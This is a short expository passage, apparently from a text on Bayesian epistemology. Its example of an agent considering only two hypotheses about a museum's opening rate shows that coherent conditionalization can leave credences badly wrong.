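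A perfectly coherent agent can still be badly wrong. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the museum opens on 80% of days and that it opens on 90%, and gives them equal credence. In fact the museum has closed permanently. A closed day is twice as likely under the 80% hypothesis, so after ten closed days the agent's odds in favour of that hypothesis are 1,024 to 1. The agent has conditionalized correctly every time and its incoherence ratio is zero, but its credence that the museum will open tomorrow is still 0.80, and no number of closed days will bring it below that.
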